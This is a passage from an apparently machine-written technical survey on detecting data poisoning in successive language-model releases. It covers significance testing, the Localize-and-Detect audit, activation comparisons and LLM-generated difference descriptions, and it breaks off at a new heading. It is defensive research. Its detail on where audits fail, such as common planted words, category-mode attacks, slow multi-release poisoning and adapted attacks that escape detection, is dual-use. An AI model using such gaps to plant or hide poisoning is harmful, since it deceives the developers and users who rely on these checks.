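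Statisticians have developed methods for a series of tests with no fixed end. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) traces them to alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008. The tester starts with a budget of permitted error, uses part of it on each test, and regains some whenever a test raises an alarm. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes a later version, LORD++, as the equivalent of Benjamini-Hochberg for such a series.

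These methods do not suit poisoning detection very well. During a long period without alarms, the error budget for each new test shrinks, so the alarm threshold becomes stricter and an attacker gains by waiting. When a shift caused by real news sets off an alarm, the budget grows even though nobody has found an attack. The 2021 paper's guarantee for correlated tests requires independence between groups of tests. The 50 topics of one update could form such a group, but different updates share the same record of past drift, so the groups would not be independent.

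Keeping the 5% limit for each update and planning for the false alarms is simpler. Twelve releases a year will produce about 0.6 false alarms on average, and most developers can handle that many investigations.

### How many prompts a topic needs

Suppose 5% of a model's answers recommend a small printer company, and an attack raises this to 20%. The usual formula for the number of independent prompts per model is

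n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the update. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 3.29 for 0.1%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The bracket comes to 0.2075 and the squared difference to 0.0225. At the 5% level, n is 7.85 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, which rounds up to 73 prompts. At 0.1%, the significance level used for 50 topics, n is 158. Testing 50 topics instead of one therefore requires about twice as many prompts per topic.

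Small changes near the middle of the scale require far more prompts to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 58% takes about 600 prompts at the 5% significance level and 1,300 at the 0.1% level.

This formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for models that answer the same questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

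Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level requires 969 questions, even if answers to the same question don't vary.

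In the running example, the shift had a standard error of 3.2 points, based on 44 flips on 200 prompts. At the 5% level, the smallest shift the test detects with 80% power is about 9 points, which is the standard error times 2.80 (the sum of the two z-values). At the 0.1% level, it is about 13 points. These figures account for variation in the answers but not for differences between training runs.

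More prompts reduce only the first kind of variation. If the flips account for 3.2 of the 4-point standard deviation in past updates, training differences account for about 2.4 (variances add, and 4² − 3.2² ≈ 2.4²). With 800 prompts instead of 200, the excess needed for an alarm at 0.1% falls from about 20 points to 15. With unlimited prompts, it would still be about 12. With 200 prompts, a record of 30 clean updates instead of ten would also lower it to about 15 points.

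A larger sample doesn't correct for a biased scoring model either. If the scorer's error rates differ between the two models and create a false shift, adding prompts makes that shift look more significant. Arawjo therefore advises against running significance tests on a language model's raw scores, even when they agree well with people's scores. In simulations with rating-scale scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

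Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the answers, and the tester uses the labels to estimate the scorer's average error and subtract it. If the squared correlation between the scorer's ratings and people's is 0.4, the resulting estimate is about as precise as one based on 1.5 times as many human labels alone.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Extra answers to the same prompt add less information than new prompts do. For three answers to each of 30 prompts, the loss depends on the within-prompt correlation, which is 0 if the answers to a prompt are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The equivalent number of independent answers is

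effective sample = total answers / (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation)

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, three answers to each of 30 prompts give an effective sample size of 90 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 45. Even an unlimited number of answers to the same 30 prompts would raise it to only 60.

Test questions about the same passage are correlated, and ignoring this makes the error bars too narrow. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the 9,622 questions provided only as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two standard errors differed by only 10%.

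Repeating each question helps more when the tester compares two models than when testing one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. In a paired comparison, much of the variation between questions cancels out because similar models do badly on the same questions. Most of the remaining variation was between answers, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the models and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

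On a mathematics test, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. If it were exactly half, the correlation between repeated differences would be 0.2, and three answers to each of 30 prompts would give about as much information as 64 independent comparisons. The figure of 45 is therefore probably too pessimistic for a shift between two versions of a model. However, Wang's results come mainly from mathematics and programming. An attack that works on recommendations but not on summaries would make the shift vary more between prompts, so repeating each prompt would help less.

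The value of repeats also depends on what the tester wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. With enough repeats, a tester can measure almost exactly how a model changed on 30 particular prompts. But users will ask other questions, so the alarm should normally be based on the change in accuracy on all such questions, which has wider confidence intervals.

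Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to make the answers less variable. In a poisoning test, a temperature of 0 would hide any shift in probability that leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, the audit caught 45 of 53 successful attacks (85%) and flagged 1 of 30 clean models (3.3%). Assume that one update in 100 is poisoned. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies between developers.

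Out of 1,000 updates, 10 would then contain an attack, and the audit would catch 8 or 9 of them. It would also flag about 33 of the 990 clean updates. Of some 41 alarms, only about one in five would be real. The share depends heavily on both the frequency of attacks and the false-positive rate:

| Poisoned updates | Real alarms if 0.1% of clean updates raise one | If 3.3% do | If 17% do |
|---|---|---|---|
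| 1 in 10 | 99% | 74% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 2% | 0.5% |

An alarm still raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 20%, because at the study's rates it multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.033, or about 25. A second alarm from an independent test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 87%.

Running the same test again does not give independent evidence, however. Sun and colleagues repeated their audit with three different random seeds for the answers, and it flagged the same clean model each time because the model had picked up a harmless phrase in training. Generating new answers could not remove that phrase. Useful confirmation has to come from another source, such as the new training text on the flagged topic.

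### The uncertainty of a measured false-positive rate

The columns for 0.1% and 17% show the approximate ends of the exact 95% confidence interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) for a false positive rate measured at 1 in 30. At an attack rate of 1 in 100, the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. The detection rate is also uncertain, at roughly 73% to 92%, but this changes the share by only a few points.

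For a result of 1 in 30, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution runs from −3% to 10%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that such intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 1 in 30 runs from 0.6% to 17%.

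The normal approximation fails when there are no false alarms, because its interval then has zero width. If the developer in the running example saw none in ten clean updates, the approximation would put the rate at exactly 0%, while the exact interval would extend to 31%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need nearly 370 clean updates without a false alarm, or about 30 years of monthly releases.

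Counting topics instead of updates mostly doesn't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues ran 430 clean checks without a false alarm. If those checks were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be at most 0.9%. But they came from only 30 models, and a model with an unusual behavior may show it on several tasks. If each model counts as one observation, the upper limit is 12%. The real limit is between these two figures, depending on how strongly results from the same model are correlated.

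Adding clean models improves the estimate of the false-positive rate more than running more tests on the same models. Sun and colleagues also audited 48 models that they had fine-tuned, each on a different task, and flagged one, two and one of them with the three seeds. Combining one of the single-alarm runs with the original 30 models gives 2 false alarms in 78 models, with an exact interval from 0.3% to 9%. This is an improvement, although models trained on a single task may not behave like models from a typical update.

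### Weighing a missed attack against an investigation

The 5% threshold is arbitrary. An alarm is worth investigating if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss from missing an attack, exceeds the cost of the investigation. If one alarm in five is real, investigating is worthwhile when missing an attack would cost more than five times as much as an investigation.

To choose the limit, the tester has to compare how many more attacks each option would detect with how many more false alarms it would cause. The figures below are for the attack that raises recommendations from 5% to 20%, with 158 independent prompts on each of 50 topics. They leave out drift, which would lower the chances of detection.

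| Limit per topic | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms per 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 5 |
| 1% | 94% | 50 |
| 5% | 98.5% | 250 |

Suppose again that one update in 100 contains such an attack. Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 1% adds 45 false alarms per 100 updates and catches 0.14 more attacks, so each additional attack caught requires about 320 more investigations. Raising it again to 5% requires about 4,500 per additional attack. At one day each, 320 investigations would take one person well over a year. That might be worthwhile for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but hardly for one that recommends printers.

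The limit can differ between topics, because Bonferroni's guarantee holds as long as the limits add up to 5%. A hospital could give five topics on vaccines and common drugs a limit of 0.5% each, and divide the remaining 2.5% among the other 45 topics, at about 0.06% each. It should set the limits before looking at the results, since a tester who has already seen a suspicious topic can find a reason to give it a higher limit.

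A developer could also set the limit from clean results. Sun and colleagues chose theirs without using clean models, and flagged a task if the same new phrase appeared in at least 60% of the answers. None of the 430 clean tests scored above 49%. If the target task was known, a limit just above 49% would have flagged 77 of the 108 poisoned models instead of 64, with no false positives in the clean tests. But a clean model will eventually score above a limit set this way. In the full audit, the clean model that set off the alarm scored 74%.

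## Searching a list of tasks when the target is unknown

A strict limit on every topic reduces false alarms but also makes attacks harder to detect, and a longer list makes this trade-off worse. A tester who doesn't know the target can instead search in two steps, using a rough measure to find the few tasks on which the two models differ most and then examining only those. Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, works this way. It is probably the most direct test so far of whether comparing two models can reveal topic-level poisoning when the target is unknown.

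### How the two stages work

Stage A ranks 141 candidate tasks by the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, using up to 30 prompts per task. The three highest-scoring tasks form a shortlist.

Stage B looks for repeated wording in the answers to the shortlisted tasks. Each model answers every prompt three times, which gives up to 90 answers per task. A program collects all strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and discards any that the base model also produced. Each string must also contain at least one meaningful word that appears in neither the prompt nor the base model's answers to that task. Without this rule, an ordinary phrase such as "quiet garden path" could count as new just because the base model had never used those three words together.

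A task's score is the share of answers that contain the task's most frequent remaining string. If the score reaches 60%, or 54 of 90 answers, the audit raises an alarm. If several shortlisted tasks reach 60%, the audit names the one with the highest score. The tester doesn't have to guess suspicious words beforehand.

### The poisoned and clean models

Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The target task was writing a poem, the next turn of a dialogue or a long story. As in PoisonForge, the planted item was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, in fixed or category mode. A third mode planted a whole sentence, such as "The next year is 1997." Each poisoned model was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The researchers also trained 30 clean models, including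 some trained on the target task with its original responses.

Many of the attacks were weak. An attack counted as successful if at least 60% of the answers on the target task contained the planted content, and 53 of the Llama attacks and 49 of the Qwen attacks succeeded.

### Results for Llama and Qwen

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Target task in the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Stage B alarm when given the target task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
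| Full audit names the correct task | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Full audit names a wrong task | 1 of 108 | 20 of 108 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The clean models in the table are from the set of 30, in which the audit flagged only that one Qwen model. For Llama, the audit named the correct task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks, or 85%. In four of the remaining eight, Stage A left the target task off the shortlist. In the other four, Stage B missed the attack even when given the target. The audit correctly reported 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. Some of those it missed would still matter in practice, since an attack that affects half of all answers can do harm.

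Stage B's alarm limit is the same 60% that defines a successful attack, so its success against strong attacks is less impressive than it looks. If the planted content includes a word that neither the base model nor the prompts used, a successful attack almost automatically reaches the limit. The planted content included such a word in 35 of the 38 successful Llama attacks in fixed or sentence mode, and Stage B detected all 35. The more informative results are how often Stage A finds the target and how often clean models set off an alarm.

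Stage A ranked the target task first for only 12 Llama models. For all the others, one of two question-writing tasks ranked higher. The first of these tasks was in the ordinary training data, and the second rose in the ranking after fine-tuning on various kinds of data, with or without poison. The first was in the top three for every poisoned Llama model and the second for 104 of them, so a shortlist of three usually had only one place left for the target. Subtracting each task's usual divergence after clean fine-tuning, in the same way as general drift, might free the other two places.

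The target was easier to find when there were more poisoned examples. It was on the shortlist for 18 of 36 Llama models with 10 poisoned examples, 25 of 36 with 30 examples, and 30 of 36 with 50 examples. The number of prompts mattered less. Using five prompts per task instead of up to 30 reduced the total across all three poisoning levels from 73 to 66.

The number of correct reports makes the Qwen results look better than they are. Nineteen of the 20 wrong reports named the same task, summarising dialogues, which also caused the false alarm on the clean Qwen model, so these alarms probably had little to do with the poison. A tester who investigated them would start with the wrong part of the training data.

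### A hit, a miss and a false alarm

One Llama model learned to mention Guatemala in its poems. After training, 87% of its 90 poems contained the word, compared with none of the base model's. This gave "Guatemala" a score of 87%, well above the limit, and the word was also the audit's first candidate for the planted content. From this result, a tester would know both the task and the word to look for in the data.

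Stage B missed another, slightly stronger attack, which made a model write about birds in 92% of the poems. The base model had also used the word "birds" in a poem, so the program discarded it no matter how much more often the fine-tuned model used it. The best remaining string was "hello", in 56% of the poems, just below the limit. PoisonForge reports web counts in which "birds" is about 20 times as common as "Guatemala", so it is unsurprising that an unpoisoned model used it.

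This miss happened because the rule required a string to be absent from the base model's answers. A tester who compared how often each model mentioned birds would have seen a large increase, unless the base model already mentioned them in most of its poems. However, this comparison would also count ordinary words that fine-tuning had made more frequent, so it would need a threshold based on clean models.

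The false alarm came from the clean Qwen model trained to summarise dialogues. The phrase "make sure" appeared in 74% of its summaries and in none of the base model's. In a separate set of 48 clean Llama models, one trained to turn structured data into sentences used the word "record" in at least 89 of 90 answers. A developer could check both terms against the training examples for those tasks fairly quickly, but an outside tester without the data would find it harder to rule out an attack.

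The strings that trigger an alarm do not always include the planted content. Of the 64 Llama models that Stage B flagged when given the target task, 15 reached the limit only through other words that recurred in the poisoned examples. The exact planted content was the first suggestion for 21 of 36 models in fixed mode but none of the 36 in sentence mode. The program couldn't have returned half of the planted sentences in full because they were longer than six words.

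### What the base model contributes

Stage B flagged 64 of 108 poisoned models when given the target task, and it raised no false alarms in 430 checks of clean models. Without the rules that use the base model's answers, it flagged 107 poisoned models but raised 96 false alarms, which came from 28 of the 30 clean models. A recurring word alone is poor evidence of poisoning because poems share certain words, as do summaries.

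In the full audit, dropping the base model's answers from Stage B raised the number of correct reports from 56 to 73, but wrong reports rose from 1 to 11. Over three rounds of generating answers, the number of clean models flagged at least once rose from 1 to 6 of the original 30 and from 2 to 21 of the other 48. Including the base model's answers therefore reduces the number of detections but makes an alarm much more credible.

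These false-alarm figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researchers designed two of Stage B's rules, including the one requiring a word new to the base model, after examining false alarms on the same clean models. The audit flagged none of six further clean models trained after the rules were final, but six are too few to establish a low rate. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 46%.

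### Testing all 141 tasks

Without a shortlist, Stage B searched all 141 tasks and flagged 106 of the 108 poisoned Llama models, but it also flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. With the shortlist, Stage B used the same answers to produce 55 correct reports and flagged one clean model.

Dialogue summarisation caused nearly all of the errors. It had the highest score in 89 of the 90 poisoned models with a wrong report and in 20 of the 21 flagged clean models. Because the task was in the shared training data, the fine-tuned models had learned wording that the base model did not use.

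The shortlist helped mainly by leaving out dialogue summarisation, since Stage A was no better than Stage B at finding the target. Ranking all the tasks by their Stage B scores put the target in the top three for 77 models, compared with 73 for Stage A, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stage A never shortlisted dialogue summarisation for a poisoned Llama model, but it did for Qwen, which led to most of the wrong reports. Setting each task's limit from the scores of clean models might have a similar effect to the shortlist without depending on which tasks reach the top three. The 141-task test used the same 60% limit for every task, so it doesn't show how well that would work.

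Longer shortlists found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The audit would have found 11 targets with a shortlist of one task, 56 with three, 61 with five and 64 with ten. It would have flagged none of the eight clean models with one or three tasks, two with five and three with ten. The shortlist also saves computing time. If the tester has stored the base model's outputs, auditing another fine-tuned model takes about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, while testing all 141 tasks takes about six and a half hours.

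### Different training data

The audit works less well when the ordinary training data covers more of the candidate tasks. The researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned Llama models with the same 30 poisoned examples each but different ordinary data:

| Ordinary training data | Successful attacks | Target in top three | Correct reports with three tasks | Correct reports with ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
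| 20 tasks | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 40 tasks | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 tasks | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| General chat | 7 | 12 | 8 | not reported |

The attacks hardly weakened as the number of ordinary tasks grew, but the target dropped out of the top three. Training on more candidate tasks changes the model's predictions on more of them, so the poisoned task stands out less. When the rest of the training data was general chat, only the poisoned examples came from a candidate task, and Stage A shortlisted the target every time.

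A shortlist of ten recovered the lost reports with 40 and 100 tasks, but with 20 tasks it produced five wrong reports and flagged one of three clean models. A tester who doesn't know how varied the training data was can't tell which shortlist length is best. The developer, who does know, could choose the length using clean models trained on similar data.

A real update may contain text related to nearly every topic on the tester's list, which would make it more like the 100-task case than the chat case. The detection rate for broad updates may therefore be lower than the high rate in the main experiment.

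### Long answers, categories and new wording

Long stories were the hardest of the three tasks. When given the target, Stage B flagged 31 of 36 poem models and 28 of 36 dialogue models, but only 5 of 36 story models. Most of the story attacks were weak, and only three succeeded. Sun and colleagues suggested in PoisonForge that this is because the planted item is a small part of a long training example, so the model learns it less reliably.

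Cutting answers short hides some of the remaining effect. The main audit stopped each answer at 512 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,024 roughly doubled generation time and increased the number of story models flagged from 5 to 11. In all six additional models, the planted content itself reached the limit.

Category-mode attacks are also difficult to detect because the model's answers can vary within the category. If it can mention any Central American country, its answers may be split between Costa Rica, Guatemala and others, so that no name appears in 60% of them. When given the target, Stage B flagged 17 of 36 category models, 12 of them only through other recurring words. It caught 13 of the 15 successful category attacks, but partly because of chance repetitions in the poisoned text. The researchers propose grouping words by meaning, which would measure the planted behaviour more directly.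 This would be easy for a known set such as countries, but the tester doesn't know which groups to look for.

Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The main tests used the same instructions for the target task as the training examples, but mostly different inputs. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions so that no four consecutive words matched, correct reports for Llama fell from 55 to 34 out of 108. The 55 comes from a repeat run; the main results had 56.

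Much of this drop occurred because the attacks became weaker. Their median success rate fell from 59% to 47%, and the number of successful attacks fell from 52 to 36. But the audit also became less reliable for the attacks that still worked, naming the correct task for 25 of 36 instead of 42 of 52. Poem attacks weakened considerably, while as many dialogue attacks succeeded as before. Since users phrase requests in their own ways, a tester could probably expect a result closer to 34 of 108 than to 55.

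The audit did poorly in a small test on other target tasks. Sun and colleagues audited 16 PoisonForge models that a simulated attacker had poisoned on very short summaries or explanations of health facts. Only one target task reached the top three. The audit correctly reported only one of the six successful attacks, and it named a wrong task for six of the 16 models. These models had only ten poisoned examples each, with one or three mentions of the planted year instead of five. That may explain the low rankings, but the result is still a reason not to apply the 85% from the main experiment to every task.

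### When the target is missing from the list

All these results assume that the target is among the 141 candidates. To test what happens when it is not, the researchers removed the target task from the list for each of the 108 Llama models. The audit classified 100 of them as clean and named a wrong task for the other eight.

The eight wrong reports still contained useful evidence. In each case, the suspicious string was the planted content, part of it, or another member of the planted category. One report would have pointed a tester to the word "Guatemala", though in the wrong kind of writing. The poison had also affected tasks similar to its target.

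Such spillover was more common than the eight reports suggest. Twenty-three of the 108 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on at least one other task, but the median model's average rate across all the other tasks was only 1%. Poem attacks spread most widely, and one affected more than 10% of answers on 106 of the 140 other tasks.

A list with close relatives of the target can therefore sometimes reveal an attack, but it is a poor substitute for including the target. The audit also gives no useful sign that the target is missing. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise, from the pattern of Stage A scores, when the list did not include the task a model had been fine-tuned on. With the targets removed, it withheld a verdict for only 2 of the 108 poisoned models. A clean result mostly means that the audit found nothing on the shortlisted tasks.

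### Comparing the models' internal activity

A developer has both models' parameters and can compare their internal computations. Sun and colleagues tried ranking tasks by changes in hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each token before predicting the next one. This put the target in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models. Ranking them by changes in the output of the last attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the text, did so for 29. Stage A put the target in the top three for 66 models with the same prompts.

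The internal measures did much better after the researchers subtracted the average change in clean fine-tuned models. The target was then in the top three for all 108. But this required a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which a tester searching for an unknown target would not normally have. In a smaller comparison, the corrected attention measure ranked the task a model was trained on first for three poisoned models and for three clean models trained on the same tasks. It therefore showed which task a model was trained on, but not whether the training was malicious.

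Perfect rankings would not have improved the full audit much either. Stage B flagged only 64 models when given the correct task, and the audit already reported 56 of these. Improving Stage A alone could therefore add at most eight more models.

Other researchers have had more success with internal activity. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), differences in internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. However, the models in that study were fine-tuned on narrow datasets, and mixing in unrelated training text mostly removed the signal. In Localize-and-Detect, poisoned examples made up less than 5% of the training data, which may be one reason the simple internal comparisons did badly.

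Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, correct for ordinary differences by training a reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure where the two models still differ. The reference learns the suspect's usual behaviour but has little chance to learn anything that rarely appears in those prompts, so a large remaining difference suggests a hidden behaviour.

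Haselhorst and colleagues used this method to rank 518 groups of ten prompts. For a suspect model that responded romantically when users described acute emotional distress, the top ten groups scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, compared with an average of 0.02 for random rankings. The score was 0.32 for a model that showed a political slant only when two conditions were both met. The researchers had specified a few groups close to the planted behaviours by hand, so the search could be harder with a list made without knowledge of those behaviours.

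In both studies, the better rankings based on model internals came from correcting for ordinary differences between the models. This suggests that the correction matters more than access to the internals alone. Sun and colleagues did not report a version of Stage A with the same correction, although it would need only the models' next-token probabilities.

### Other attacks and training methods

The audit also worked when fine-tuning updated all of a model's parameters. PoisonForge had found that attacks on full fine-tuning were nearly ineffective with ten poisoned examples, but these experiments used 50 or 100. At the lower of two learning rates, none of 36 attacks that planted names succeeded. At the higher rate, 16 succeeded, and the audit named the correct task for 15 of them. In further attacks that planted years, animals and places, it correctly reported all 22 that succeeded. It flagged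 none of 18 clean models trained in the same way as the name attacks. Full fine-tuning does not always protect a model, and the audit's success does not depend on LoRA leaving an unusually clear trace.

Model size made little consistent difference in a smaller comparison. The audit correctly reported 8 of 12 poisoned models each for Llama at 8 billion parameters and Qwen at 3, 7 and 14 billion. It reported only 4 for Llama at 3 billion, because Stage A shortlisted the target only for the poem attacks.

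Stage A also helped locate two kinds of attack published by other researchers. One poisons the training data so that a whole type of request, such as writing Python code, triggers the planted behaviour. Stage A ranked Python requests first among 47 groups of prompts in all four pairs of models tested. In another test with 14 groups, it ranked them first for six of seven poisoned pairs and for none of eight clean pairs. The other attack edits a model's parameters directly to change its behaviour on a concept such as physics. Stage A ranked the target concept in the top three of 33 groups for seven of eight models. The researchers did not run Stage B on these attacks, so they did not measure how many false alarms a full audit would raise.

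There is little evidence about attackers who know how the audit works. In one trial with 12 models, only two of the adapted attacks still worked, and the audit caught both. In an earlier trial, two attacks still worked and one of them escaped detection. Four successful attacks are far too few to estimate how often a determined attacker would escape detection.

### From one fine-tuned model to successive releases

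Each test in Localize-and-Detect compares a base model with a single fine-tuned version. The paper does not test successive releases, where both models have already been trained as assistants and the newer one may have been trained on a much larger and more varied batch of text. The earlier release would resemble the updated model more closely than a base model does, which should help, but a broad update could change the model's behavior on many topics at once, as in the experiment with 100 training tasks. Poison added slowly over several releases might never rank near the top when each release is compared only with the previous one.

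Stage B would also need changes for the running example. An attack that makes a chatbot more favourable to a printer company need not introduce any new words. Both models already mention the company when a prompt asks about it, so Stage B would discard its name just as it discarded "birds". The tester could keep Stage A to choose the topics, then measure the shift on each one with a scoring model. The tester would have to set the alarm limit using clean updates put through the same search, because choosing the topics with the largest differences makes large shifts more likely even without an attack.

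## Having a language model describe the differences

The scoring model in the running example marks answers as favourable or not. If an update taught the chatbot to push expensive service contracts without changing how favourably it described any company, the score would not change. The string search that Sun and colleagues used detects only recurring wording. Another option is to have a language model compare both models' answers to the same prompts and describe the difference, then to test that description on prompts the language model has not seen. The test is necessary because a language model asked for a difference will usually describe one even when there is none.

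*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this method. GPT-4o read pairs of answers from two models, five pairs at a time, and proposed scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judged new pairs on each scale. They judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. *VibeCheck* dropped scales on which the judges barely agreed or the two models barely differed, then showed GPT-4o the pairs that the remaining scales had failed to separate and asked for more scales. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, the final scales were 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer.

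Dunlap and colleagues also checked the method against 200 people who had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. It found most of the differences these people had noticed but missed two, one of which was that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. They suspect that GPT-4o missed both because it has the same weaknesses. This could matter for detecting poisoning, since a model that fails to recognize a claim as false may be less likely to single it out. It could still report that the claim appears in only one model's answers.

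### From a proposed difference to a statistical test

The method that Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe has a stricter test. It compares a model before and after a deliberate change, in five steps:

1. An embedding model converts each prompt to numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar meanings. Both models answer all the prompts under the same settings.
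2. The tester splits each cluster's prompts into one part for proposing a difference and another for testing it.
3. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model in the first part and describes how they differ, in at most about 100 words.
4. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads this description and one answer from the second part. It doesn't know which model wrote the answer, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the first model as described.
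5. A Mann-Whitney test checks whether the first model's answers really tend to get higher ratings, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits false discoveries over all the clusters.

The Mann-Whitney test considers every possible pair of one answer from each model and counts how often the first model's answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. The resulting share is the AUC. With *N* ratings per description, half for each model, the smallest statistically significant AUC is roughly

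0.5 + z / √(3*N*)

With 135 clusters, the strictest p-value threshold is 0.05/135, which corresponds to a z of about 3.4. A description with 200 ratings then needs an AUC of about 0.64 to meet it.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. GPT-5 often combines several differences in one description, and just one of them may account for the whole result. GPT-5 also summarizes the themes that recur across descriptions, but the researchers did not test this summary statistically.

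### Recovering 36 personas

To test whether the method finds a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring wealth. They used 36 personas, with four runs for each. The prompts asked whether the model would say various statements. The evaluation left out statements about the planted persona itself, so the method had to detect the Hindu persona, for example, from answers on other subjects. In one case it did so from the reply to a statement about same-sex attraction, where the copy cited the Vedas.

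In every run, the description from at least one of the 35 other clusters matched the persona, according to a language model that acted as judge. On average, 65% of the clusters produced a match. The average is more informative, because one match in 35 is a low bar for a judge that agreed with human raters on only 77% to 83% of descriptions. (The two human raters agreed with each other on 77%.)

Some personas were much easier to recover than others. A wish to influence the world appeared in 88% of clusters. Atheism, opposition to abortion and support for gun rights appeared in only 42% to 48%, because they came out mainly when a prompt touched on a related subject. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in 10%, probably because the model tended not to express it even when instructed to. Topic-level poisoning should be harder to find than any of these personas, because a good targeted attack affects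 very few answers, while a persona instruction applies to all of them.

### Ten edited facts and a drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes to models, using three collections of prompts. Persona contains statements about values, personality and beliefs, sorted into 135 categories that served as the clusters. In BOLD, the model is given the first few words of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies and has to complete them. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed the test, averaged over three runs.

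| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten facts edited in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter "unlearned" by Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

After training on reasoning, the model kept to the question better, presented itself more often as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harmful ideas more consistently. GPT-5's summary also cites six descriptions in which the trained model introduced Chinese political themes. A tester looking for poisoning would want to investigate a subject-specific shift like this.

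The knowledge-editing result is the most relevant to poisoning. The researchers used ROME, which directly changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. One edit placed the last home of the theatre director Abel Seyler in Tirana, Albania, and another placed Mohammad Naseem's in Tajikistan. The edits raised accuracy on the ten requested answers from 36% to 98%.

A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token when the model is asked about a Persona statement, found almost no other change. These probabilities moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average over the 135 categories. But the longer answers had changed considerably. The edited model often turned to politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When it completed sentences about film and television actors, it often made them exiles,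 political prisoners or assassination victims. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.88 on prompts from the same cluster but only 0.56 on other clusters. The edited model also turned open questions into questionnaires, which Pope and colleagues think may come from the format of the editing prompts, and it was more likely to justify deception.

Nobody choosing topics from a list of the ten edits would have included Hollywood actors, which is a good argument for open-ended descriptions. However, the edited model also repeated and contradicted itself far more often, so a person who read a few dozen answers would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Editing parameters directly may have different side effects from training on poisoned text.

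### Unlearning and the choice of prompts

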